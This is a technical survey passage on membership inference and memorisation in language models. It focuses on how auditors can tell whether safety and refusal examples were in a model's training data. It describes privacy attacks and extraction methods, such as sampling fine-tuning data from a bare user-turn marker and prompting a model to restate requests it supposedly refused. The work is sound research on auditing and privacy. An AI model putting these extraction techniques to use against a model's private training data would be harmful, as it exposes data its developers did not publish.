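The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes them and trains a small number of added weights. The table shows the share of members that the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate when the models were fine-tuned on news articles.

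| Target model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, so other settings may leak more or less. Even so, an auditor needs to know which method the developer used before interpreting a negative result.

On the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the attack still found 98.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one candidate in ten is a member, precision would be about 99%, which meets the 95% standard from the first section. With LoRA, the attack found 4.3% of members, and precision would be about 83%.

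These results are striking for a test that takes so little compute, but they may not hold for refusals. In one experiment, the non-members that the attack wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members in general, and the pretrained model had predicted them unusually badly. Many refusals are also short, and a model that has not yet learned to chat may predict them badly. Fine-tuning could then raise the probability of refusals that were never in the data, and the attack would flag them. A checkpoint that had learned to chat but had not yet been trained on safety data would be a better reference, but developers who mix safety examples into their general fine-tuning data have no such checkpoint.

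### Attacks that read only generated text

Comparing losses requires the model's probability for every token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open model, but a commercial chatbot often returns only its answer.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation. The tester gives the model the first half of a text and asks it to continue, usually 50 times. The tester then calculates each continuation's coverage, which is the share of words in the real second half that belong to a run of words also found in the continuation. Only runs above a minimum length count. Finally, the tester combines the coverage scores, for instance by taking the highest.

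Suppose the real ending is "please call a helpline or talk to someone you trust today", and one continuation is "You could talk to someone you trust, or call a doctor." If only shared runs of at least three words count, "talk to someone you trust" covers 5 of the continuation's 11 words, so coverage is 45%. The words "call a" also appear in both, but that run is too short to count.

The example also shows a weakness of the method for safety data. Taking the highest result relies on models rarely reproducing text they never trained on. But any chat model might advise someone to talk to a person they trust, and the attack doesn't correct for such stock phrases.

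Hallinan and colleagues tested the attack on the fine-tuning data of the open TÜLU models. Its AUC ranged from about 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for plain loss. These figures are probably too high for both methods, because the members and non-members may well differ in style. The members came from datasets that TÜLU's developers had selected, and the non-members from datasets they had considered and rejected.

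*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that trains a copy of the target model with reinforcement learning, rewarding continuations that resemble the real ending of a candidate text. The model is expected to learn to reconstruct its own training data more readily than other text. The reward also counts resemblance to the endings of other candidate texts, so that the training does not just teach the model the answer. Although the attack scores generated text, it requires the model's weights, so it does not work on a closed chatbot.

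The most informative test used Tülu 3, a later model from the same series. Members and non-members came from the same dataset, either WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) or Aya (instructions in many languages). Active reconstruction reached AUCs of 0.66 on WildChat and 0.67 on Aya, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for sampling without the extra training. Subtracting the pretrained model's loss did about as well, at 0.66 and 0.68, with far less work.

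Yin and colleagues report their highest AUC, 0.98, for a small model trained on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The non-members were answers that Google's Gemini gave to the same questions. A model that had picked up DeepSeek's general style would tend to produce the same result, even if it didn't remember any particular answer.

### When members and non-members differ

The same problem affects many published tests, often because their members and non-members come from different periods. Outsiders rarely know what a company's model trained on, but they know it can't have trained on text written after its training data ended. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, therefore uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. These labels are fairly reliable, but the newer articles mention people, products and events that the older ones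 could not, so a program could sort many of the articles correctly by vocabulary alone.

A blind baseline is a program that tries to distinguish texts that were in the training data from texts that weren't, without querying the model. The usual version is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each group. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the groups differ in ways unrelated to the model, and an attack may be detecting the same differences. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2025) reported in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that blind baselines could outperform the published attacks.

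*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) had already cast doubt on those attacks. It found that attacks on pretrained models were often ineffective, and that apparent successes tended to come from differences between the member and non-member texts. The paper's own test set, MIMIR, took both groups from the same collections, but it kept non-members even if up to 80% of their 13-token sequences also appeared in the training data. A model has in effect trained on much of such a text, which makes a good attack look worse than it is.

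Hallinan and colleagues show how much the choice of non-members can matter. On an updated version of WikiMIA, where members and non-members were different articles, their attack had an AUC of 0.84 against GPT-4. On a harder set, which paired 2016 versions of articles with versions of similar length from 2024 or later, the AUC fell to 0.57. GPT-4 looked more exposed than the older GPT-3.5 models on the first set, but slightly less exposed on the second. This is probably because GPT-4 can write a plausible continuation about events it knows of, but not about events after its training data ended. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models resist membership inference better, but only the harder set supports that conclusion.

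An auditor of safety data could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the members come from a developer's dataset where most answers open with the same apology, and the auditor writes the non-members by hand. A bag-of-words classifier would separate the two from the apology alone. Using harmless requests as non-members would be worse, since any attack would then partly detect harmful topics. Running a blind baseline first takes minutes. Chen and colleagues included one, and its AUC stayed near 0.50, so differences in vocabulary do not explain the success of their attack.

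### OLMo-Detect

The most careful comparison so far is *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that uses the published data of OLMo 2 to build matched groups from nine sources, covering every stage of the model's training. It draws non-members from the same sources as the members and excludes any that share 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. The remaining non-members have an average overlap of 5.3%.

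They then searched for a set of members with the same number of texts, nearly the same total length and closely matching word frequencies. They also matched dates where these were available. For sources with a quality threshold, they took members from just above it and non-members from just below. A bag-of-words classifier scored within 0.02 of guessing on every source.

On these matched texts, 15 attacks that are not trained on labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. The best was zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, with 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and Min-K%++ only 0.56. An attack trained on labelled examples also reached 0.68, but it fell to 0.61 on sources outside its training data.

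The results varied widely by source. The table gives average AUCs for the more successful attacks (overall AUC of at least 0.60).

| Source | Training stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pretraining | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 0.50 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| Maths questions from a web forum | Mid-training | 0.61 |
| WildChat conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.62 |
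| Aya instructions | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 |
| Answers to WildChat prompts | Preference optimisation | 0.50 |

Mid-training is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller amount of higher-quality text. Only the purpose-built maths sets were noticeably easier to detect, both in mid-training and in the reinforcement learning data. Shi and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters more than the stage. They considered repetition as a possible cause, but the web pages were hard to detect even though they appeared nine times on average. However, their count may miss some repetition in the maths data, because the GSM8K training problems appear in mid-training and again in reinforcement learning, where a set of worked examples precedes them.

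Uniform data can also reverse an attack's results. The ReCaLL attack puts a known non-member in front of the candidate text and measures how much this lowers the candidate's probability, on the premise that the probability falls more for members. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.10, which means it ranked members below non-members in about 90% of pairs. All the problems follow the same format, so the non-member in front served as a helpful example instead of a distraction. Safety data in which one stock answer follows every prompt might cause a similar reversal.

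To measure the effect of the matching, Shi and colleagues kept the non-members and replaced the members with a random selection from the same sources. They could do this for seven of the nine. AUCs changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of plain loss rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31. A tester therefore can't correct for a poor comparison by assuming the reported AUC is somewhat too high.

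OLMo-Detect contains no safety data. The fine-tuning mixture for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 includes three safety sets, CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which together have 110,983 prompts, about 12% of the total. Shi and colleagues list all three as fully used in training, which left no examples to serve as non-members. The nearest substitutes are WildChat and Aya, which were hard to detect. But safety sets also resemble GSM8K in being purpose-built and often uniform, and the benchmark does not show which comparison is better.

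It also excludes attacks that use the pretrained model as a reference, so 0.68 is not an upper limit for fine-tuned models. The much higher figures for those attacks come from models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves, typically on a single dataset. OLMo 2 was trained on a mixture of 19 datasets, followed by preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Results for Tülu 3, which had similar training, suggest that a simple reference comparison on such a model reaches an AUC below 0.7. The newer attacks might do better, and testing them on OLMo 2 would be a natural next step.

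### Paraphrased training data and membership as evidence

Even a well-designed attack may fail if the developer reworded the data before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility for copyright disputes in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They imagine a judge, a prosecutor who claims that a model trained on a certain text, and an accused developer who may have paraphrased the text before training. The judge never sees the training data and has to decide by comparing a score with a threshold. They argue that, to be useful as evidence, the score should change very little when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning.

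To test this, they wrote a program that leaves headings, citations and code unchanged and paraphrases each prose passage three times. It keeps the paraphrase that best combines the original meaning with low overlap in wording. They fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on the original texts and others on paraphrases. They then ran nine attacks, always with the original texts as candidates.

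The attacks detected some membership when the model had trained on the originals, but were much weaker when it had trained on paraphrases, though some signal survived in certain set-ups. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference attacks are "insufficient, on their own, as a standalone mechanism" for copyright auditing. They also point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling on training with books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

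Whether the attacks failed in this experiment depends on the definition of a member. The model never trained on the exact original text, so "non-member" is correct under the definition that most of the field uses, but wrong for a judge who wants to know whether the developer used the work. Yin and colleagues tested their attack under both the strict definition and a looser one that counts paraphrases as members, and rewording affected it less than some others. On olympiad problems that they had divided at random, paraphrasing lowered its AUC only from 0.71 to 0.69, while the AUC of the comparison with a pretrained model fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

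A positive result has a different weakness as evidence, because its false-positive rate is hard to measure. Measuring it requires non-members from the same source as the suspected training data, but an outsider testing a closed model usually has only texts that are newer or come from elsewhere. OLMo-Detect shows that results become unpredictable with such texts.

A developer may paraphrase safety data without meaning to hide anything, for example by generating many rewordings of the same harmful request to make a model's refusals more reliable. The model could then refuse a request because it was trained on a near copy, and a membership test on the request's exact wording might find nothing.

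## What it means for an example to be memorised

A model trained on a paraphrase may have learned the content of the original text without being able to repeat any of its sentences. Whether that counts as memorisation depends on the definition. Researchers use the word for writing out training text exactly, for reproducing its content in other words, and for doing better on an example because it was in the training data. The last, called counterfactual memorisation, is the closest to what LiRA measures.

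### Extraction of exact text

The usual test for extraction gives the model the beginning of a training text and compares the model's continuation with the real one. The model normally uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that extraction becomes more common with larger models, more copies of the text in the training data and longer prompts.

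A strict test treats an ending with one wrong token as a failure. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, instead count the tokens in the ending that are not the model's top prediction, given the real text before them. They tested ten-token endings on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data. The model predicted all ten tokens in 10.5% of the texts and missed one or two in about 19%. Chen and Shokri describe every ending with at least one miss as partially memorised. That label is too broad, because some of those endings had hardly any correct predictions, and a model can predict common words correctly without having trained on the text.

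A model can also produce an exact match by predicting the text without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended, which it could not have memorised. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token endings the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match much better evidence of memorisation. An exact match on a short stock refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised it.

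Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that small models trained on enough deduplicated text completed training texts no more often than unseen ones. They attributed all the remaining extraction to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object that supposedly unseen texts often have near copies in the training data, and that one failed procedure does not discredit extraction in general. Both groups agree that an exact match proves little unless it is compared with matches on similar unseen text.

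A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a later book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher probability than anything original in the newer one, which is evidence of memorisation. But only 12.3% of the older book would probably appear within 100,000 attempts. They propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes both tests. This distinction helps explain why Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership scores and extraction.

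### The same content in other words

Exact matching also misses generated text that gives the same advice as a training example in different words. Barbero and colleagues use a measure called approximate semantic memorisation. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They count a generated text as memorised if its similarity to some training example is at least 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. They chose this threshold by hand after looking at examples.

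Similarity alone does not show where the content came from. Two refusals of the same request will resemble each other even if neither model trained on the other's answer. As with exact matches, the tester needs to know how similar the answers would have been if the model had not trained on the example.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, includes a test that separates memory for wording from memory for content. The test inserts one of two paraphrases into the training data and checks which one the trained model assigns a higher probability. The models began to favour the inserted version after as few as four copies. Since both versions mean the same thing, the preference shows memory for wording. Conversely, *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models often learn facts and styles without memorising any training document word for word.

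### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorisation by the effect of training on an example:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]}_{\text{IN: trained with } x}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]}_{\text{OUT: trained without } x}$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* measures how well that model does on the example *x*. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues set *M* to the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. For safety data, *M* could be the share of answers in which the model refuses the request.

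Two invented examples each pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. Models trained on the first example refuse its prompt 95% of the time, and models trained without it refuse 93% of the time, so its counterfactual memorisation is 2 percentage points. The refusal hardly depends on that example, although the model may have learned it from similar ones. For the second example, the rates are 95% and 10%, so its counterfactual memorisation is 85 points, and a model usually refuses the prompt only if it trained on that example. An auditor who tested only a model trained on both examples would see the same refusal rate for each.

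An example's counterfactual memorisation depends on the choice of *M*. Training on the first example might barely change the refusal rate but make the exact wording of its answer much more probable, for instance because the answer names a particular helpline. Its counterfactual memorisation would then be low if *M* measures refusal and high if *M* measures the probability of the exact wording.

Measuring this one example at a time would take far too much computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn would take millions of training runs. Training models on random subsets of the data avoids this, as it does for LiRA. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300.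 For each document, they subtracted the average performance of the models trained without it from that of the models trained with it.

Detecting small differences still takes many models. With 128 models, half of them trained on the example, and one answer from each, the standard error in both invented cases is between 4 and 5 points. That is small enough to detect the 85-point effect, but not to distinguish a 2-point effect from zero.

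The documents with the highest scores tended to have unusual features, such as text in capitals, tables or several languages. Pages generated from a template had low scores. Among about 38,000 news articles with near copies in the data, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Duplication makes a text easier to extract, but it lowers counterfactual memorisation because models that miss one copy usually train on another. A low score for a refusal could therefore reflect either a general grasp of harm or many near copies of the same prompt in the training data.

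### Cheaper estimates

A developer could train just two models on opposite halves of the data and compare them. *TRAP* (2026) points out that this gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of including an example, but the estimate is noisy because it also reflects chance variation in the split and the training runs.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid retraining altogether. They use difference-in-differences, a method from economics, on checkpoints saved during a single training run. They compare the model's performance on a batch of examples before and after training on it, then subtract the change on held-out examples over the same period:

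$$\hat\tau = (Y^{\text{batch}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{batch}}_{\text{before}})-(Y^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the average log-probability of a token rises from −2.6 to −2.3 in the batch and from −2.5 to −2.4 in the held-out texts. The batch's log-probability rose by 0.3, but it would probably have risen by 0.1 anyway, so the estimate of memorisation is 0.2.

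This calculation assumes that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it as much as on the held-out texts. For safety data, the held-out texts would have to be similar refusals. The method gives an average for a batch, not a figure for each example. Its advantage is that it describes one actual model, whereas averages over many runs describe a training recipe. Measured this way, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger Pythia models, and much of what a model had memorised early in training had faded by the end of its first pass through the data.

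Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single example, also without retraining. They start from the finished model's parameters θ and approximate what the parameters would have been without *x*:

$$\theta_{-x} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x)$$

*N* is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇*L* describes how small parameter changes would affect the loss on *x*, and the matrix *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. The tester compares the model's performance on *x* before and after adjusting the parameters. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) used influence functions in this way to measure memorisation in language tasks.

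The derivation assumes that training has fully converged and that the loss has a simple bowl shape. Lesci and colleagues note that language models typically satisfy neither condition. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Under the Influence*. They removed all the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, retrained the model to check whether it failed to learn it, and examined which sentences the influence functions had ranked highest for the original model. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. Influence functions might similarly link a refusal to examples that share its phrasing but have nothing to do with the harm.

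Lesci and colleagues also show that extraction estimates counterfactual memorisation by assuming that the OUT value is zero. This assumption is reasonable for a long, distinctive passage, which a model would almost never write without having trained on it, but it fails badly for common refusals. In the first invented case, it would attribute all 95 points to the example instead of 2.

### Counterfactual memorisation and membership scores

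LiRA also compares IN models with OUT models. Counterfactual memorisation is the distance between the two averages, but the success of a membership test depends on how large that distance is compared with the variation between training runs. If the losses in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, then for a single example

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

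where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This AUC is the chance that a model trained on the example has a lower loss on it than a model that wasn't.

| Difference in average loss | Standard deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.998 |

The first two rows have the same counterfactual memorisation, but a tester would find membership much harder to detect in the second. In the third, the effect is a tenth as large, but detection is almost perfect because the losses hardly vary between runs, even though the example made almost no difference to the model's answers. Morris and colleagues observed a similar gap in practice in some of their models, where a membership test scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall while the extraction rate was zero.

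If the tester can see only whether the model refuses, one refusal of the first invented prompt multiplies the odds of membership by 95/93, or about 1.02, which is almost no evidence. One refusal of the second multiplies them by 9.5. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the second refusal raises the probability of membership only from 1% to about 9%.

### Memorisation in bits and the limits of capacity

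Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in a single model by how much the model helps to compress a text. A text with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode. To exclude what any good model would know, they compare the target with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \max\!\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

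If an answer takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the target, the target has 40 bits of unintended memorisation. As with membership attacks, the result depends on how well the reference model predicts refusals.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. They added data until the total stored information stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised individual examples until the data exceeded this capacity. Memorisation per example then fell, and the models began to predict unseen text better. They conclude that most modern models train on too much data for a simple loss test to detect whether an average example was in the training set.

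Safety fine-tuning sets are much smaller. By the same measure, a model with a billion parameters could store about 3.6 billion bits. Twenty thousand answers of 200 tokens each, with an average loss of 2 nats per token, would take about 12 million bits, or 0.3% of that. The comparison is rough because pretraining has already used much of the capacity. Still, lack of space is unlikely to force a model to learn a general rule about harm instead of storing individual answers.

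### Why accurate models may need to memorise

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that classifiers sometimes need to memorise training examples to be accurate on new ones. The argument assumes that data consists of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. A model often cannot classify a rare group correctly until it has trained on at least one member of it.

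Any large dataset contains many groups represented by a single example each. Learning that example's label improves accuracy if the group is common enough to turn up again among new examples, but is practically useless if the group is very rare. The training algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from one example, so it has to memorise all such examples to avoid losing the useful ones.

Feldman calculated how much a model's error rate increases if it does not fit examples that are the only ones from their group. In a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on, about 17% of the examples are of this kind. With ten equally common classes, a model that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

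Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The difference is modest, but the memorised pictures clearly helped the model classify new ones.

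More direct evidence came from measuring influence, which uses the same formula as counterfactual memorisation but tests the models on a different example, *x′*:

$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x')=\mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x')\big]$$

Particular memorised training pictures made the models noticeably better at classifying 1,462 test pictures, about 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, a single training picture was responsible. In most cases the two pictures looked alike.

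Feldman's theory does not cover free-form text, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. But the argument applies naturally to rare kinds of harm. If only one safety example uses a certain slang name for a poison, a model trained on it may refuse other requests containing that name, while a model trained without it may answer them. In that case, the example has high counterfactual memorisation, and the first model has also generalised from it.

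### The memorisation map

Counterfactual memorisation is a difference, so a score of 2 points could come from rates of 95% and 93% or from 12% and 10%. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) keep both numbers by placing each example on a map. The horizontal axis shows the performance of models trained on the example, and the vertical axis shows the performance of models not trained on it. Examples on the diagonal have no counterfactual memorisation, and the score rises towards the bottom right corner.

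One study compared how well models produced 5 million translation examples with and without training on them, using 40 models per language pair, each trained on a random half of the data. Models could usually produce literal translations whether or not they had trained on them. They had not learned many of the inaccurate translations even after 100 passes through the data. Few examples had very high counterfactual memorisation, meaning that models produced them well after training on them and poorly otherwise, but training on examples with high counterfactual memorisation improved translation quality the most.

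The table places four invented safety examples on the same map, using refusal rates.

| Training example, paired with a refusal | Trained on it | Not trained on it | Difference | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burglary request, one of thousands like it | 95% | 93% | 2 points | Top right |
| A request using a rare slang name for a poison | 95% | 10% | 85 points | Bottom right |
| A harmless question about killing a frozen computer program, refused by mistake | 80% | 5% | 75 points | Bottom right |
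| A garbled request with no clear meaning | 12% | 10% | 2 points | Bottom left |

The slang request and the computer question are close together on the map, although one refusal is useful and the other is an error. Feldman's argument involves the same difficulty, since the algorithm cannot distinguish a useful rare example from a useless one. The top right corner is also ambiguous, because a model might refuse the burglary request because it detects the harm or because it refuses anything that mentions a locked door.

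Testing other prompts can help resolve both cases. If training on the slang example also raises the refusal rate for new requests that use the same name, the model has learned more than one answer. If training on the computer question makes the model refuse other questions about frozen programs, it has also generalised, but from a mistake.

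## Traces left by fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Chat models can be trained on safety examples through supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. Researchers have found that these examples leave the strongest traces where training depends directly on their wording, and the weakest in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers.

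Only one fine-tuning experiment and one small check on preference data used safety data. The rest of this evidence comes from general instructions, code, mathematics or film reviews. Those results show how each training method behaves, but they may not apply to safety data, which is more uniform than most.

### Sampling the fine-tuning data

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with special markers where each user or assistant turn begins. These markers usually first appear in post-training, the stages after pretraining. Barbero and colleagues reasoned that a model given only the marker that opens a user's turn would continue with text like its post-training data. They sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 13B this way and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each text.

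How many of these texts count as memorised depends on the measure. String matching counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and a common standard requires a similarity of at least 0.9. Hardly any of the generated texts met that standard, but many more passed the previous section's embedding test, which compares meanings and has a threshold of 0.95. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts the extracted data at least tenfold.

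One generated text shows why string similarity and embedding similarity disagree. The text is a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, and a fine-tuning example asks the same question with different wrong options. Their string similarity is only 0.70, but their embedding similarity is 0.99. The model almost certainly memorised the example, because both texts give the same working with the exponents written as ordinary digits, so that 12³ appears as "(12)3". A model that had only learned to write arithmetic questions would be unlikely to reproduce that error.

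Other matches are less convincing. In one generated problem, Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, she was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister. The model may have memorised that example imperfectly, or it may have learned the usual form of such problems and written a new one. The tenfold figure is consistent with both explanations, because a model that had learned only the general pattern would also match the training data more often in meaning than in wording.

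Barbero and colleagues expected the generated texts to come from the same distribution as the training data, but report that they were closer to the training examples than one would expect. They did not measure how close a new text from that distribution would be, and with 939,000 examples to search, even a new question may have a near match. The most relevant comparison they made used 1,000 texts that began with only the start-of-document marker. The average similarity to the closest fine-tuning example was 0.857 for these texts and 0.892 for texts that began with the user marker. Starting with the user marker therefore produces text more like the fine-tuning data, but it would do so whether the model had memorised examples or only learned their distribution.

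A held-out comparison could show whether close matches between a model's outputs and its fine-tuning data come from memorisation or only from learning the distribution. A developer would split the data randomly into two halves, keeping near copies together. The halves need to be the same size because a larger collection offers more chances of a close match. The developer would then train a model on one half, sample from it, and search both halves for close matches. A model that had learned only the distribution would match both halves about equally often. If 1,000 generated texts reached a similarity of 0.95 with the half used in training and 900 reached it with the other half, only the difference of about 100 would be evidence of memorisation.

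Even a clear difference between the halves would not mean that fine-tuning alone was responsible. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared in pretraining or mid-training, or if the fine-tuning data contained several versions of it.

They also trained a new model on about 930,000 of the generated texts. On most benchmarks it came close to a model trained on the original data, but it scored 50% instead of 66% on a test of following precise instructions. This shows that the generated texts are useful, but they could be useful without containing any memorised examples. None of the benchmarks measured refusals, and the reported similarities cover all of the fine-tuning data, not the safety examples in particular.

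### Regenerated safety data

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless tasks can weaken its safety training. Mixing some of the original safety data into the new training set helps prevent this, but few developers publish that data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) therefore had the model generate a substitute.

Fang and colleagues' prompt tells the model that it has refused a specific request on a topic such as theft or self-harm, and asks it to repeat the request. They also write the opening words of the model's reply so that it continues by stating the request. No such refusal took place, so the model has to recall a request from training or make one up. They collected 512 candidate requests for each of 38 topics, removed near duplicates and irrelevant requests, and had the model answer the rest. When a safety classifier flagged an answer as unsafe, they told the model that the request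 was harmful and asked it to refuse.

OLMo 2 was the only model in the study with published safety data, so only its generated data could be compared with the original. The comparison used MAUVE, which scores how closely two whole collections of texts resemble each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Compared with OLMo 2's own safety data | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data generated by OLMo 2 | 0.455 | 0.646 |
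| Average of three public safety datasets | 0.293 | 0.244 |

The generated data is clearly closer to the original than the public datasets are. But MAUVE compares collections rather than individual texts, so a model that invented every request could still score well if the mix of topics and styles matched the original.

Fang and colleagues support their method with a formula for the difference between the original safety data *C* and the generated data *Ĉ*:

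$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C\,\|\,\hat C)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\hat D)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term on the right compares the original requests *D* with the generated ones. The second compares the original answers μ with the model's own answers to the same requests. Fang and colleagues describe both terms as small. The MAUVE score of 0.455 is weak evidence that the first term is small, because it shows only that other datasets are further away. The score between two random halves of the original data would show how high a perfect imitation could score.

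They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on five harmless tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions. In each case, safety data made up a tenth of the training examples. The harm score is how often a classifier flagged the model's answers to harmful test requests as unsafe, averaged over the five tasks.

| Safety data mixed in | Harm score |
|---|---|
| Model before the new fine-tuning | 0.60% |
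| None | 0.95% |
| Original safety data | 0.60% |
| Generated data, unsafe answers left in | 0.55% |
| Generated data, unsafe answers rewritten | 0.50% |
| Aegis, a public dataset | 2.53% |
| BeaverTails, a public dataset | 14.01% |

The generated data preserved OLMo 2's safety about as well as the original did. The gap between 0.60% and 0.50% is one answer in a thousand, too small to show that the generated data is better. The test may also favour this model, because two of the four sets of test requests come from WildJailbreak and WildGuard, which also supplied part of OLMo 2's safety training data.

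These results could occur even if the model had memorised no examples. Training a model on its own refusals reinforces what it already does, whether or not it has seen the requests before. With Llama 3, recall seems to have contributed very little, since nearly all of the benefit came from rewriting the unsafe answers as refusals. Its harm score was 6.28% with no safety data, 5.91% with the raw generated data, and 0.58% after the rewriting.

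### Preference pairs

A preference pair gives a tester two answers to work with. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack called PREMIA that uses both. It compares the target with a reference policy, which is usually the same model just before preference training. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the score is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the answer:

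$$\rho(y)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A high ratio is evidence of membership for a chosen answer, and a low ratio is evidence for a rejected one. To test a whole pair, PREMIA subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's:

$$\Delta\rho=\rho(y_{\text{chosen}})-\rho(y_{\text{rejected}})$$

In one pair from the first section, the chosen answer offers a frank note about the washing-up and the rejected answer supplies an insult. If preference training made the note 1.5 times as likely and the insult 0.4 times as likely, the pair's score is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. If training changed neither probability, the score would be 0.

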